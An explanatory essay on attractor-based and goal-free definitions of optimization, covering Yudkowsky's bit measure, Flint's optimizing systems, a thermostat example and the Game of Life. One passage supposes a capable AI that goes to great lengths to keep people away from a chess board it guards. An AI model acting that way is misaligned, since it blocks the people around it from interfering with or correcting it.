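# Attractor-based and goal-free definitions of optimization since 2008

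## Counting optimization in bits, and why the goal causes circularity

In mathematics, to optimize is to look for the input that makes a function as large or as small as possible. A loose community of writers on agency, decision-making and artificial intelligence uses the word more broadly, for any process that brings part of the world into a state that would hardly ever arise by chance. Examples include natural selection, an engineer working on a car, a chess program and perhaps a thermostat. These writers mostly agree on the clear cases but not on a definition. *Defining optimization*, an undated page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, says that the field has no accepted formal definition and that people tend to know optimization when they see it.

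Measuring how well a process optimizes is hard largely because one apparently has to say what it optimizes for, and for most processes nobody has written that down. People usually infer the goal from what the process brings about. Since 2008 several people have looked for a goal-free definition, one that requires no ranking of outcomes and no utility function. They want to improve on, or do without, a simple way of counting optimization in bits.

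### The 2008 measure

In *Optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) set out to explain what he meant by intelligence, starting with how rare good outcomes are. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, and most arrangements that make a running vehicle would serve a driver less well than the Corolla. An engineer who ends up with a working car has therefore hit a tiny target in an enormous space, and smaller targets take more optimization to hit.

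Three things turn this thought into a number. The first is a state space, the set of configurations the system could be in, as the analyst describes it. Next comes a measure, a rule that gives each set of states a size. With finitely many states the analyst can simply count them, or weigh them by their probability. Last, there has to be a preference ordering: a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, ties allowed, without any numbers for how much better. The optimization bits are then

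bits = −log₂ (size of the set of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached ÷ size of the whole state space).

If a process with 1,024 equally sized possible outcomes reaches the fourth-best, four outcomes rank at least as high, including the one reached. That is one in 256, or 2<sup>−8</sup>, of the total, so the process scores 8 bits. The best outcome would score 10 bits and the worst 0, because every outcome ranks at least as high as the worst. Each further bit halves this fraction, and 20 bits correspond to about one in a million. *Measuring Optimization Power*, which Yudkowsky published six weeks after the first essay, uses a logarithm because real optimizers reach outcomes so improbable that plain fractions become unwieldy. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

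Despite the word "preference", the formula doesn't require anyone to prefer anything. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page of the Dovetail wiki, points out that a system can move up an ordering without containing anyone who has preferences. For example, a ball rolling downhill moves up an ordering in which lower is better. The same page notes that an ordering shows whether a system is moving up, but comparing how strongly two systems do so requires something more, such as a measure.

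*Measuring Optimization Power* describes the measure as the probabilities that would hold if there were no optimizer, so the bits express how surprised an observer who believed that would be. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, a later and more formal version of the same idea, says that the analyst has to choose the measure. His example is a rocket that carries samples from a distant planet back to Earth. An analyst could spread probability evenly over all the space that contains the two planets, or only over the outcomes that release as much energy as the fuel holds. The more the analyst assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival is and the fewer bits it scores.

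### How a rock scores ten bits

Yudkowsky himself asked how anyone can know a mind's preference ordering. His second essay sharpens the question with an example. If someone flips a coin 30 times and writes down the random-looking string that results, how could anyone tell that no mind wanted exactly that string? If a mind did want it, that mind got its way against odds of about a billion to one, and the formula gives it 30 bits.

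Any system can be made to score as an optimizer by choosing the preference ordering to fit its actual state. Suppose a rock lies at rest in one of 1,024 possible places. If the ordering puts that place alone at the top and ties all the others below it, only one outcome in 1,024 ranks at least as high as the actual one. The rock then scores 10 bits, as many as a designer who has found the best of 1,024 designs. The formula does not rule this ordering out. Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) works through the arithmetic and adds that the score is infinite in continuous systems, where a single state has probability zero.

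Counting just the change in score solves this problem only for things that stay put. Altair's framework calls this change relative optimization, defined as the score of the final state minus the score of the starting state. A rock that stays where it is scores zero under every ordering. But a rock that has tumbled down a slope scores the full 10 bits under an ordering that puts its landing place alone at the top and its starting place at the bottom.

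The measure is circular because counting bits requires a goal, and the goal comes from the same behaviour whose bits one wants to count. If one derives the ordering from the outcome and then scores the outcome by that ordering, the result is fixed in advance. Trying every goal and keeping the one with the highest score does not help. A commenter who suggested this in *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, immediately saw that everyone's goal would turn out to be that the laws of physics hold, and that everyone would be succeeding perfectly.

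Decision theory has a similar argument. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, which ranks the outcomes and also measures how much better one is than another. For any behaviour, one can write a utility function that the behaviour maximizes. Katja Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. Its utility function could return 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about whole histories, noting that an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other. If every other history gets 0, this function is the rock's ordering with numbers attached.

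The researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Ronny Fernandez (2019), who summarizes this argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that it is technically sound but objects that it misses a connection between goal-directed behaviour and coherence. Coherence here means that an agent's choices satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The objection does not dispute that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, which is the claim that matters for counting bits.

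### Is a trivial target a real problem?

Most people who have worked on the subject do not think so. *Defining optimization* calls such cases trivial optimization targets and does not consider them a serious challenge, though it adds that a good definition has to clear the matter up. In the first comment under *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that without a narrow enough prior on possible preferences, we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of something, and that it was interesting that this caused so little trouble in practice.

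Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that most things we usefully call optimizers have preferences that stay stable for longer than we observe them. An observer can therefore guess the preferences from early observations and check the guess against later ones. A preference ordering made up after the thirtieth coin flip does not help predict the thirty-first. Where a made-up goal does predict correctly, a description that mentions no goal often predicts just as well. *Measuring Optimization Power* remarks that if a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to add that the coin wants to come up heads.

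Altair gives the most careful version of the reply in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, using an analogy. With a fair coin, twenty heads in a row are exactly as probable as any other particular string of twenty flips, about one in a million. Yet everyone who sees twenty heads concludes that the coin is rigged. This inference is sound because the observer has a second hypothesis, a coin that always lands heads, which makes the result certain. If one coin in a thousand always lands heads, then after twenty heads the odds are about a thousand to one that this is such a coin.

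A coin rigged to produce a particular random-looking string would explain that string perfectly too. But there are 2<sup>20</sup> possible strings, each with its own rigged coin, so if the same one-in-a-thousand chance of rigging is divided evenly among them, each rigged coin has a prior probability of about one in a billion. The odds therefore stay at about a thousand to one for a fair coin. Like one of these rigged coins, an ordering with one arbitrary state at the top fits the evidence as well as any hypothesis could, but there was no reason to expect it beforehand.

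This seems right, and it does deal with the rock, but only by adding an assumption about goals. An observer who finds twenty heads suspicious already has a view about which kinds of rigging are plausible, and an observer who finds a final state special already has a view about which goals are plausible. The bare formula contains no such view. Hanson's word "prior" is accurate, because a prior over orderings has replaced the free choice of an ordering. Several writers have tried to justify that prior by penalizing complicated goals. Altair also offers a more relaxed defence, that people who measure optimization nearly always have some goal of their own in mind. That is probably true of engineers, but it gives little help to somebody who meets an unfamiliar system and wants to know what, if anything, it is steering towards.

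### Whether, how much, and towards what

Measuring optimization in bits involves three separate questions: whether optimization is occurring, how much of it there is, and what it is directed at. *Measuring Optimization Power* keeps them apart by treating evidence as a limited supply. An observer uses some of it to support the hypothesis that an optimizer exists, some to infer its target, and some to estimate its power. The resulting model must then justify that use by predicting the remaining evidence.

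Once somebody has supplied an ordering, the bits measure the amount of optimization, but they do not by themselves settle whether anything was optimizing. A commenter on the same essay gave an example. Suppose we know that any optimizer nearby would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe an outcome worth 10. Without optimization, an outcome at least that good has only a one in 1,024 chance. The observation is still evidence against an optimizer, because an optimizer would have done far better. To judge whether an optimizer was present, we need to compare the probability of the actual outcome with an optimizer to its probability without one, and the formula contains only a rough stand-in for the second probability.

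An observer can sometimes be confident that optimization took place and have no idea of its final purpose. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose cables turn out to be flexible superconductors that work at high temperature and carry large currents. Something clearly selected those cables for carrying electricity, whatever the electricity was for. The example is persuasive, but it does not eliminate goals altogether, because the observer already has a standard for judging the cables, which is how well they carry current from one place to another.

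A goal-free definition might therefore answer one question well and another badly, and it would be unfair to dismiss it for failing at a question it wasn't meant to answer. Every proposal must still be checked for whether it needs a goal in advance and, if it doesn't, whether some other free choice takes the goal's place.

Plenty of recent work openly fails at the first step. Altair treats the ordering as an input parameter, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several measures, takes preferences as given, as either an ordering or a utility function. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, drops the ranking and instead looks for systems that keep moving towards a small target set of states even after a perturbation, which is an outside change to the system's state while the process is running. For a definition like that, the second half of the test matters most.

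*Robust Constraint*, an unfinished set of notes, lists several choices that the 2008 measure alone leaves open: how much of space and time the preference ordering covers, where the description of the system and its measure come from, and whether "the system" includes the agent. Scoring a whole course of events, not just a final state, also requires choosing how to combine the scores from different moments, for example by taking the minimum or the median. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) calls this "yet another free parameter to set". Other proposals need a baseline, meaning the distribution or course of events that would result if the supposed optimizer were absent, frozen or randomized.

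Every scientific measurement involves some choices, so needing one is not a flaw in itself. If changing the choice while the system's behaviour stays the same shifts the figure only a little, it resembles a choice of units. But if the analyst can change it to make the same behaviour count as optimizing for anything they like, the choice is effectively a goal.

### A room with sixteen temperatures

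A room with a thermostat is a simple example for comparing the proposals. The room can have any whole temperature from 12 to 27 °C, which makes 16 states, all equally likely at the start. The thermostat heats the room by one degree per time step below 19 °C, cools it by one degree per step above 20 °C, and does nothing at 19 or 20 °C. Within seven steps, the eight starting temperatures from 12 to 19 °C lead to 19 °C, and the eight from 20 to 27 °C lead to 20 °C.

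The room is a dynamical system, which consists of a set of states and a rule that determines how each state changes over time. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through from a given start. The pair {19, 20} is an attractor, a set of states that the system approaches from all nearby starting states and then stays in. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it, which here includes all 16 temperatures. If somebody opens a window and the room drops to 14 °C, it climbs back to 19. A perfectly insulated room without a thermostat would stay at 14, and no temperature would attract any other.

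Under the 2008 measure, the room's score depends on how the temperatures are ranked. If 19 and 20 °C tie for first and everything else ranks below them, the thermostat has hit a target of two states out of 16, or one in eight, which scores 3 bits. If warmer temperatures always rank higher, a room that settles at 20 °C scores only 1 bit, because half of the 16 temperatures are at least as warm. If 14 °C alone ranks first, the insulated room that stays at 14 °C without a thermostat scores 4 bits, more than the thermostat scored for holding a comfortable temperature.

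Each of the 16 states is already a simplification. For example, "19 °C" covers an immense number of arrangements of the air molecules. Grouping many detailed states into one described state is called coarse-graining. Whole degrees are convenient, but an analyst could just as well use half-degrees, or only "cold", "comfortable" and "hot".

Two more quantities come from information theory, and both apply to probability distributions rather than single outcomes. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify a system's state. If state *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the entropy is −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log₂ *p<sub>i</sub>*. The room starts with an entropy of 4 bits, because it takes four yes-or-no questions to identify one of 16 equally likely temperatures. The calculation doesn't require ranking the temperatures, so entropy appeals to anyone looking for a goal-free definition.

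Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from one distribution with a code built for another. If the outcomes follow *P* and the code is built for *Q*, it equals Σ *P*(*i*) log₂ (*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)). For example, a code built for a fair coin uses one bit per flip. If the coin always lands heads, no bits are needed, so the divergence is 1 bit per flip. In the reverse case, the divergence is infinite, because a code built for a coin that always lands heads cannot encode the tails that a fair coin produces. A definition of optimization that uses KL divergence therefore has to specify which distribution describes the system and which is the reference.

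## Systems that converge to a target set despite perturbation

A room with a thermostat, which returns to 19 or 20 °C after somebody lets in cold air, is a simple example of what Alex Flint calls an optimizing system. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small target set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, even if something perturbs it on the way. An analyst can apply this definition without a ranking of outcomes or a utility function, but several of its terms need explaining to show what else the analyst has to supply.

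### What each part of the definition requires

The system includes both the thing that does the work and the thing it works on. Flint's example is a team of people building a house inside a closed chamber that also holds their food, beds, power supply, materials and blueprint. He treats all of it as one physical system whose state changes under the laws of physics. He treats computer programs the same way, so the states of a running program are physical arrangements of the computer's atoms, not just the numbers the program is working on. Otherwise, he argues, we would be studying an inert part of a system while something outside that part acted on it.

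Treating the system as literally closed causes a problem, because any sealed chamber eventually runs out of power, its contents decay, and it ends up full of a uniform gas, whatever it was doing before. Flint doesn't find this very worrying, since physicists routinely describe steady states without mentioning the heat death of the universe. He suggests either assuming an outside power source or requiring convergence only up to some time *T*.

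The basin of attraction always has an edge, and Flint says that a system pushed past it "dies". If someone scrambled the atoms in the builders' chamber thoroughly enough, no builders would be left and a house would no longer tend to appear.

The target set has to be small compared with the basin. It can contain one state or many, and a perturbation may change which of them the system reaches. The size requirement excludes things that merely stay as they are. A rock on a beach remains a rock, but it doesn't get there from a wide range of other states. A cap that keeps water in a bottle is excluded for the same reason. Flint does not say how small the set must be, so it is unclear whether a target set containing all the states but one would qualify, as one reader asked.

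"Evolve towards" is also less precise than it sounds. A commenter under the essay pointed out that either the system must reach the target set, or we need a way to tell whether it is getting closer. The second option would mean ranking all the states by their distance from the target, which makes it unclear why we should single out a target set at all. It seems safer to require that the system reach the set, as the room does within seven steps.

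### Overwriting a number in a running program

Flint's main example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It minimizes (*x*² − 2)². At each step it calculates the slope of this function at its current estimate, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and moves the estimate downhill by a thousandth of that amount. The estimate starts at 1, where the slope is −4, and moves to 1.004 and then to about 1.008. After more than a thousand steps the slope is almost zero and the program stops near 1.41421356.

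Now suppose somebody pauses the program halfway and overwrites the current estimate with 3. At 3 the slope is 84, so the program moves to 2.916 and keeps going down until it reaches the same answer as before. The interference changes every later step and probably the number of steps. Most software does not recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable that a web server is using to answer a request, the server will probably crash or send back something wrong.

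The program recovers only from changes to that one variable. Changing the memory that holds its instructions would most likely break it. Flint also makes the basin too large by including every number the variable can hold. If the estimate is overwritten with −1, the program converges to the negative root, −1.41421356, because the function is equally small there. If it is overwritten with 0, the program stops at once because the slope there is zero. If it is overwritten with 100, the steps overshoot further each time until the numbers become too large for the computer.

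The example still works, since estimates from 0.1 to 15, for instance, all lead back to the positive root. But even in a program of a few lines, finding the basin takes some work, and the basin changes if we count both roots as targets. Flint had written that a fully converged run gives exactly the same digits with or without the interference, but when a reader asked about the last digit, he agreed that most numerical algorithms are not quite that stable.

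### Builders and trees, billiard balls and satellites

Like the program, the builders reach their target despite perturbation. If someone enters the chamber at night, removes a few walls and moves the timber, the builders will repair the damage the next day, and the finished house will still match the blueprint.

A tree is a more surprising case because it has no mental plan of its final form. Flint considers a sealed cube of space, 100 metres on each side, containing fertile soil, air and one tree. The target set contains the arrangements in which the tree has grown as large as it can, and the basin contains every arrangement with a living tree or a viable seed. If someone shifts the soil, strips leaves or saws off a branch, the tree will keep growing towards its full size. Even if it is cut off at the base, it may sprout a new trunk. Its final shape will differ, but the target set includes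 many full-grown shapes, which together are still a minute fraction of all the ways to arrange those atoms.

Rolling billiard balls eventually come to rest, but if somebody moves one ball a few inches while the others are in motion, they will all probably stop in different places. A small push changes a satellite's orbit only slightly, but nothing brings the satellite back to its old orbit. Neither system recovers from the disturbance, so Flint does not count either as an optimizing system. Both verdicts assume a natural choice of target, such as a particular final arrangement of the balls or a particular orbit.

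Later in the essay, Flint gives the satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into. This conflicts with his earlier verdict, which fits the definition better. Trajectories that start near an attracting limit cycle move onto it, but a satellite that has been pushed stays in its new orbit.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness is one of three ways in which Flint says optimizing systems can differ. It is how many kinds of perturbation a system can recover from, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can probably still reach its destination after someone moves it to another street, but not after someone corrupts the critical code in its computer. Adding a capable robot to a ball in a valley makes the system more robust, because the robot could lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. Flint therefore sees optimization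 as a matter of degree, with the ball alone at the weak end.

But comparing the sizes of perturbations is difficult. Flipping an off switch is a tiny physical change, yet it can stop a system that would have overcome almost any obstacle in its surroundings. One commenter argued that measuring perturbations in an interesting way requires already knowing which part of the system is doing the optimizing. He preferred to define an optimizer by the computation it carries out, such as planning towards a goal. Under that definition, the switch stops the computation, but optimization is no longer identified from behaviour. He also noted that a definition based on planning would exclude evolution.

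Duality is how clearly a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A system in which a robot moves a vase divides easily. The robot can cope with someone moving the vase, but a small change to its own circuits may disable it. A tree does not divide in this way. Its DNA is hard to single out as the optimizing part, because every cell has its own copy and the DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it isn't the optimizing part either, because it isn't in the cube of space where the tree is growing.

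Another commenter argued that a well-built AI ought to survive the loss of a server or a corrupted disk and still be the thing doing the optimizing, so looking for a fragile centre in sturdy surroundings could fail to detect it. Flint agreed that this duality is not a good test of whether a system contains something like an AI.

A system is retargetable if a very small change to it can give it a different target set. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different valley floor. Flint places the tree in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would mean editing the DNA in all its cells. Turning the dial is enough to retarget the thermostat. Making its sensor read three degrees too low would also work, and the room would then settle three degrees higher. Interfering with the heater is more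 likely to break the system than to retarget it. One reader concluded that it is generally easier to change an agent's target by altering what it senses than by altering what it acts with.

A system can satisfy the definition without being retargetable. But retargetability matters for the question of goals, because it distinguishes systems whose target depends on a small, replaceable part from systems whose target depends on their whole physical shape. When people say that something has a goal, they usually have the first kind of system in mind.

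### Two departures from Yudkowsky, and a way to count bits

Flint names two differences between his definition and the one in *Measuring Optimization Power*. First, Yudkowsky starts from a mind and a part of the world it has shaped, and infers the mind's power from the result, while Flint looks at the whole system without assuming that it contains a mind or that a mind could be separated from its surroundings. Second, Yudkowsky identifies optimization by how improbable the final state would have been without an optimizer, while Flint identifies it mainly by whether the system keeps moving toward its target after a perturbation.

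The second difference reduces the circularity described earlier without requiring a prior over goals. Flint's definition depends on what would have happened from other starting points and after other disturbances, as well as on the observed outcome. An analyst who claims that a motionless rock was aiming for its present position therefore has to predict that it will return there when someone moves it, which it won't do.

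Flint's test classifies and describes a system but does not measure how strongly it optimizes. One possible measure, in bits, is log₂(*B*/*T*), where *B* is the number of equally weighted states in the basin and *T* is the number in the target set. The thermostat takes 16 starting temperatures to 2 final ones, so it scores log₂(16/2) = 3 bits. This measure extends the definition and does not appear in *The ground of optimization*. In the discussion afterwards, Flint suggested comparing the size of the target set with the size of the basin to get a degree of optimization, and said that a rock, for which the two are equal, would have a degree of zero. The logarithmic measure also gives zero in that case.

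The 2008 formula also gives the room 3 bits if 19 and 20 °C tie for first place. The two counts agree because the basin here includes every state. Suppose the heater does not work below 16 °C, so a room at 12, 13, 14 or 15 °C stays at that temperature. A room that goes from 17 to 19 °C still scores 3 bits by the 2008 formula, because only two of the 16 temperatures rank that high. But the basin now has 12 states, so the new count is log₂(12/2), or about 2.6 bits. The results differ because the 2008 formula measures a single outcome, while the new count measures the system and falls when the system works from fewer starting points.

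The formula ignores speed, so a room that takes a week to warm up scores the same as one that takes an hour. It also ignores how easily the thermostat can be broken, unless the list of states includes the condition of its wire. Without that, a thermostat that a child can disable by pulling out a wire scores the same as one behind a locked panel. The formula still depends on the choice of measure, and nothing about the room requires giving whole degrees equal weight.

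### Is this just an attractor?

Flint says that his optimizing systems are very close to dynamical systems with attractors. One review of *The ground of optimization* calls the clause about perturbations redundant. If every state in the basin leads to the target set, a system perturbed to another state in the basin will still reach the target set. Without that clause, the definition is the standard concept of an attractor. Flint also wondered whether mathematicians study systems that converge in some dimensions but not others, such as a ball that can settle anywhere along the floor of a trough. The reviewer replied that this is completely standard.

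When a system's full state has been described, a single perturbation is equivalent to starting the system from a different state. In a room with a thermostat, for example, cooling the air to 14 °C in the middle of a run has the same effect as starting a run at 14 °C, so checking both adds nothing. Robustness to such perturbations then describes how far the basin of attraction extends and in which directions.

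An attractor in a closed room does not guarantee recovery from a disturbance that continues. Suppose an open window cools the room by two degrees at every step while the heater warms it by one. Starting at 19 °C, the room cools by a degree each step and doesn't recover while the window stays open, even though the thermostat could bring it back from any of these temperatures if the window were closed. Flint doesn't say whether his definition requires recovery under constant interference. If it does, the clause about perturbations is not redundant, but he would have to specify how often and how strongly the outside world may interfere.

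The clause also suggests a practical test. Someone who has only seen the room stay at 19 °C cannot tell whether the cause is a thermostat or good insulation, but opening the window for a minute will probably show which it is. This way of defining purpose is older than the essay. One commenter noted that people inspired by Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, were already trying in the 1950s to describe purposeful behaviour as robust convergence to a goal state.

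The same reviewer also objects that the definition ignores learning. An agent that learns can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas an attractor belongs to one system with one set of dynamics. Ignoring learning puts runaway global warming and the spread of bacteria in the same class as AI, although these dangers call for very different responses. This is a good reason not to treat "optimizing system" as another name for "agent", and Flint doesn't. He treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems, and trees as optimizing systems that are not agents, but he says little about what distinguishes agents from the rest.

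### A deterministic world on a grid

Real trees and builders have far too many states for anyone to check a definition on them exactly. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) applies Flint's ideas to a much simpler world, Conway's Game of Life, which is an infinite grid of cells that are each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules are deterministic, so the initial arrangement of the board determines every later one.

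The rules do not mark where an object ends and its surroundings begin, so Krakovna and Kumar separate the two only at the start. They place a pattern of cells in a context, which supplies the rest of the board, and then run the rules. A pattern counts as an optimizing system relative to a set of contexts *C* and a property *P* if the resulting history has property *P* in every context in *C*. Adding contexts to *C* or narrowing *P* makes the requirement harder to meet, so one can vary robustness smoothly.

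Perturbations also become part of the world. Some contexts contain other live cells that will collide with the pattern, and nobody changes a cell from outside. One reader thought this loses nothing, since we can always enlarge the state space to include the experimenter. Krakovna and Kumar were less sure, and thought there are probably outside perturbations that no context could represent.

An eater is a small stable pattern that can absorb certain patterns that run into it and then regain its shape. It passes the test if those collisions are the contexts and its intact shape is the property. A glider, a group of five live cells that travels diagonally, fails for the same reason as the satellite, because nothing puts it back on course if a collision deflects or breaks it. A block, four live cells in a square, persists if nothing touches it, but persisting undisturbed is not enough to pass.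 The grid can also contain patterns that act as general-purpose computers. Changing a few cells of such a pattern's stored program could give the whole pattern a different target, which is retargetability in Flint's sense. An eater has no stored program, and a small change to its cells will usually ruin it.

Krakovna and Kumar first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because scattered live cells die out and leave it empty again. Then they noticed that every finite pattern qualifies by this standard, because stray cells that are too sparse to survive and far enough away will die before they can affect the pattern. They found this result uninteresting and revised the post.

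A reader suggested accepting the result and separating the board into parts that do not affect each other. He compared it to a universe in which two distant planets are about to collide while people on Earth go about their business. The universe as a whole robustly reaches a state in which the planets have collided, but we would not credit the people with that. Separating independent parts seems sensible, but it means giving up some of Flint's insistence on looking only at the whole system, because we now have to decide which part a given convergence belongs to.

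### Optimizers that the definition leaves out

Some processes that seem to be clear cases of optimization do not move gradually from a wide basin to a small target set. For example, a program can minimize *x*² − 6*x* + 10 by gradient descent, or by setting the slope, 2*x* − 6, to zero and solving for *x* = 3. The second method does not produce a series of improving guesses. If someone changes the 6 in the slope to an 8 before the last step, the program returns 4 and nothing corrects the error. Without that interference, it solves the problem exactly, and faster than gradient descent does.

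The commenter who raised this case thought the definition should not need time, since a mathematical optimization problem consists of a function and a set of allowed inputs, with no reference to time. Flint called the case fascinating, but asked why needing time should count as an objection, other than the inelegance of not being able to tell from a single snapshot whether optimization is happening. Flint's reply is fair for physical processes, because a physical computer takes time to do anything, but it doesn't explain how the one-step solver fits the definition.

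Another reader tried to fit the solver into the definition by looking at the memory location where the answer will go. That location can contain any number before the program runs and contains 3 afterwards, so the basin is every possible content and the target set is the single value 3. But a program that always writes 7, and solves no problem, fits the definition in the same way. When the first commenter asked whether every program with an output was now an optimizer, the reader replied that this was pretty much the case. This reading counts the solver as an optimizer, but it removes the contrast Flint began with, between the square-root program and ordinary software.

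Many direct methods contain iterative ones. The quadratic formula, for example, includes a square root, which a computer may find by repeatedly improving a guess. The guesses then converge to the square root rather than to the solution of the original equation. An observer who looked for attractors inside such a program would find real ones but could still misjudge the program's overall purpose.

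Systems that only preserve a state pose a different problem. A commenter imagined a highly capable AI whose only aim is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which abandons that aim once anyone disturbs the pieces. If the system is described by the position of the pieces, its basin and target set are the same, so it fails the requirement that the basin be larger than the target set, as the rock did. Yet the AI might go to great lengths to stop people from reaching the board. The commenter proposed dropping the requirement, but the definition would then include the rock too.

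A more detailed description may work better. If the states include the people in the room as well as the pieces, the system starts from many situations in which somebody is approaching the board and ends in the few where nobody can get near it. Under this description the AI has a basin larger than its target set, and the rock still does not. But the analyst has to know which details to include, and it is hard to see how they could know that without already suspecting what the AI is guarding.

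An unbounded aim has no target set. The example in the discussion was a traveller who always tries to go faster, whatever his current speed. Flint accepted that a target set cannot represent a direction without a destination. In his own essay, he similarly treats a person trying to make money as part of an optimizing system and notes that a bank balance has no upper limit. The difficulty disappears if the list of states is finite. A heater that always makes the room warmer has 27 °C as its target if the scale ends there, but only because the analyst ended the scale at that point.

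Several commenters proposed replacing the target set with a utility function and keeping the perturbations. A system would then be optimizing if its utility rises robustly, including after a perturbation lowers it. This covers the traveller, and also a system that reliably gets close to the best state without reaching it. Flint worried that some ranking of states would make any system an optimizer, which is the old circularity. One commenter answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If the rock is moved out of the box, nothing further happens, so no utility rises unless we allow a function that gives every state the same value. Flint agreed that such a function should not count, just as a target set that contains every state should not.

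The perturbation requirement excludes some made-up goals, but not enough of them. If we rank the states of a billiard table by how little energy the moving balls have, the table counts as optimizing for stillness, because friction slows the balls and will slow them again after anyone moves or pushes one. Flint gave a more general example, a utility that rises with entropy. Physics would guarantee that this utility increases in practically any closed system.

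He came to think that a ranking might work if it included a degree of optimization, a measure of how tightly the system's behaviour is constrained relative to the size of its basin. Rankings that give almost every state nearly the same value would then score close to zero. He asked whether anyone knew of a suitable measure. He added that it could not depend on the size or shape of a peak in the utility function, because a peak represents a destination and the traveller has no destination.

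## How the choice of states and target set changes the result

To apply Flint's definition, the analyst has to decide which variables make up the system's state, how to measure the size of a set of states, which perturbations to allow, and how long to wait. Changing any of these can change whether the system counts as optimizing, or how many bits of optimization it is assigned, even if the physical system behaves the same way.

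### Variables and sizes

The list of 16 temperatures leaves out the fuel in the heater, the air outside and the motion of every molecule. The room can converge only because of these omissions. Its rule merges states, because a room at 19 °C may have been at 18 or 19 °C one step earlier. Under the laws of classical mechanics, each complete state of a closed system has exactly one predecessor, so states never merge. With finitely many states, a rule that never merges them can only rearrange them, so a set of starting states never leads to a smaller set of final states. In a complete description, rooms that started at different temperatures would still differ, for example in how much fuel the heater had burned.

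One commenter on *The ground of optimization* argued from the second law of thermodynamics that no closed physical system literally satisfies the definition. This seems right if "state" means the complete physical state. A growing tree satisfies the definition only if we describe it in a way that ignores most of what its atoms and surroundings are doing.

Whether a target set is small also depends on what counts as one state. Flint considers the whole universe, which is drifting towards a nearly uniform gas. The great majority of possible arrangements of matter are close to that condition, so the target set fills almost the whole basin. He concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one. But he is counting arrangements of particles. If we instead counted each large-scale pattern of temperature as one state, the nearly uniform patterns would be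 a tiny minority, and the universe would count as a strong optimizing system. A commenter makes a similar point about an unevenly heated metal bar, whose temperature always evens out, and thinks that large-scale states are usually the right ones to count because people care about them.

Splitting each of the room's 16 temperatures into two half-degree states leaves the score at 3 bits, because 32 starting states now lead to 4 final ones. But if the thermometer reads half-degrees only outside the comfortable range, there are 28 uncomfortable states and 2 comfortable ones, and the score rises to log₂(30/2), or about 3.9 bits. Weighting the temperatures unequally also changes the score. If 19 and 20 °C together carry half of the total weight, because the room is usually that warm even without heating, the thermostat scores only 1 bit. Such weights already depend on a baseline, in this case the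 room's temperature without heating.

### What may disturb the system, and for how long

The thermostat can correct for an open window but not for a cut wire. To allow for both, we can add the condition of the wire to the state, which gives 16 states with the wire intact and 16 with it cut. A room with a cut wire stays at whatever temperature it has, so the 32 starting states lead to 18 final ones, 2 with the wire intact and 16 with it cut. The score falls from 3 bits to log₂(32/18), or about 0.8 bits, because we added states in which the wire is cut, although the thermostat itself is unchanged.

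The line between a system and its perturbations isn't always obvious. Flint does not count a satellite as an optimizing system, but one reader replied that atmospheric drag gradually brings a satellite down, so it converges to burnt wreckage on the ground. Many satellites also carry small rockets that hold them in orbit. If the rockets are part of the system, the target is the orbit and drag is a perturbation. The target becomes the wreckage if the system instead includes drag and the rockets are treated as the perturbation.

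The two descriptions are compatible because they correctly predict what happens under different conditions, one with working rockets and the other without. But an analyst who refers only to "the satellite" hasn't specified which description to use, so the definition can't yet be applied.

Time matters for the satellite too. It should stay in orbit for a few years, but over a much longer period it may fall because its rockets eventually run out of fuel. In the room, the time limit affects only the score. After three steps, the 16 starting temperatures have narrowed to 10 (15 to 24 °C), which gives log₂(16/10), or about 0.7 bits. Reaching the full 3 bits takes seven steps.

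Waiting as long as possible does not solve the problem. In an ergodic system, almost every trajectory eventually visits all parts of the state space and spends time in each in proportion to its size. *Defining optimization* points out that in some sense such a system cannot optimize, because its trajectories spread out again, and suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory. That is sensible, but someone then has to choose a suitable period, since a tree hardly grows in a day and will probably be dead after ten thousand years.

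### Four variables that always return to zero

A commenter on Flint's essay found a way to make almost any system look like a powerful optimizer. For example, the description of the room with the thermostat could include four extra variables, each either 0 or 1, that the rule sets to 0 at every step. The room's 16 states become 16 × 16 = 256, all of which lead to one of two states, 19 °C or 20 °C with all four variables at 0. The score rises from 3 bits to log₂(256/2) = 7 bits, although the heater works exactly as before. With a thousand such variables, the score would be 1,003 bits.

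Adding the irrelevant variables raises the score only because the rule erases their starting values. If the four variables kept their values, each of the two final temperatures could occur with any of the 16 combinations. There would be 32 final states, and the score would still be log₂(256/32) = 3 bits.

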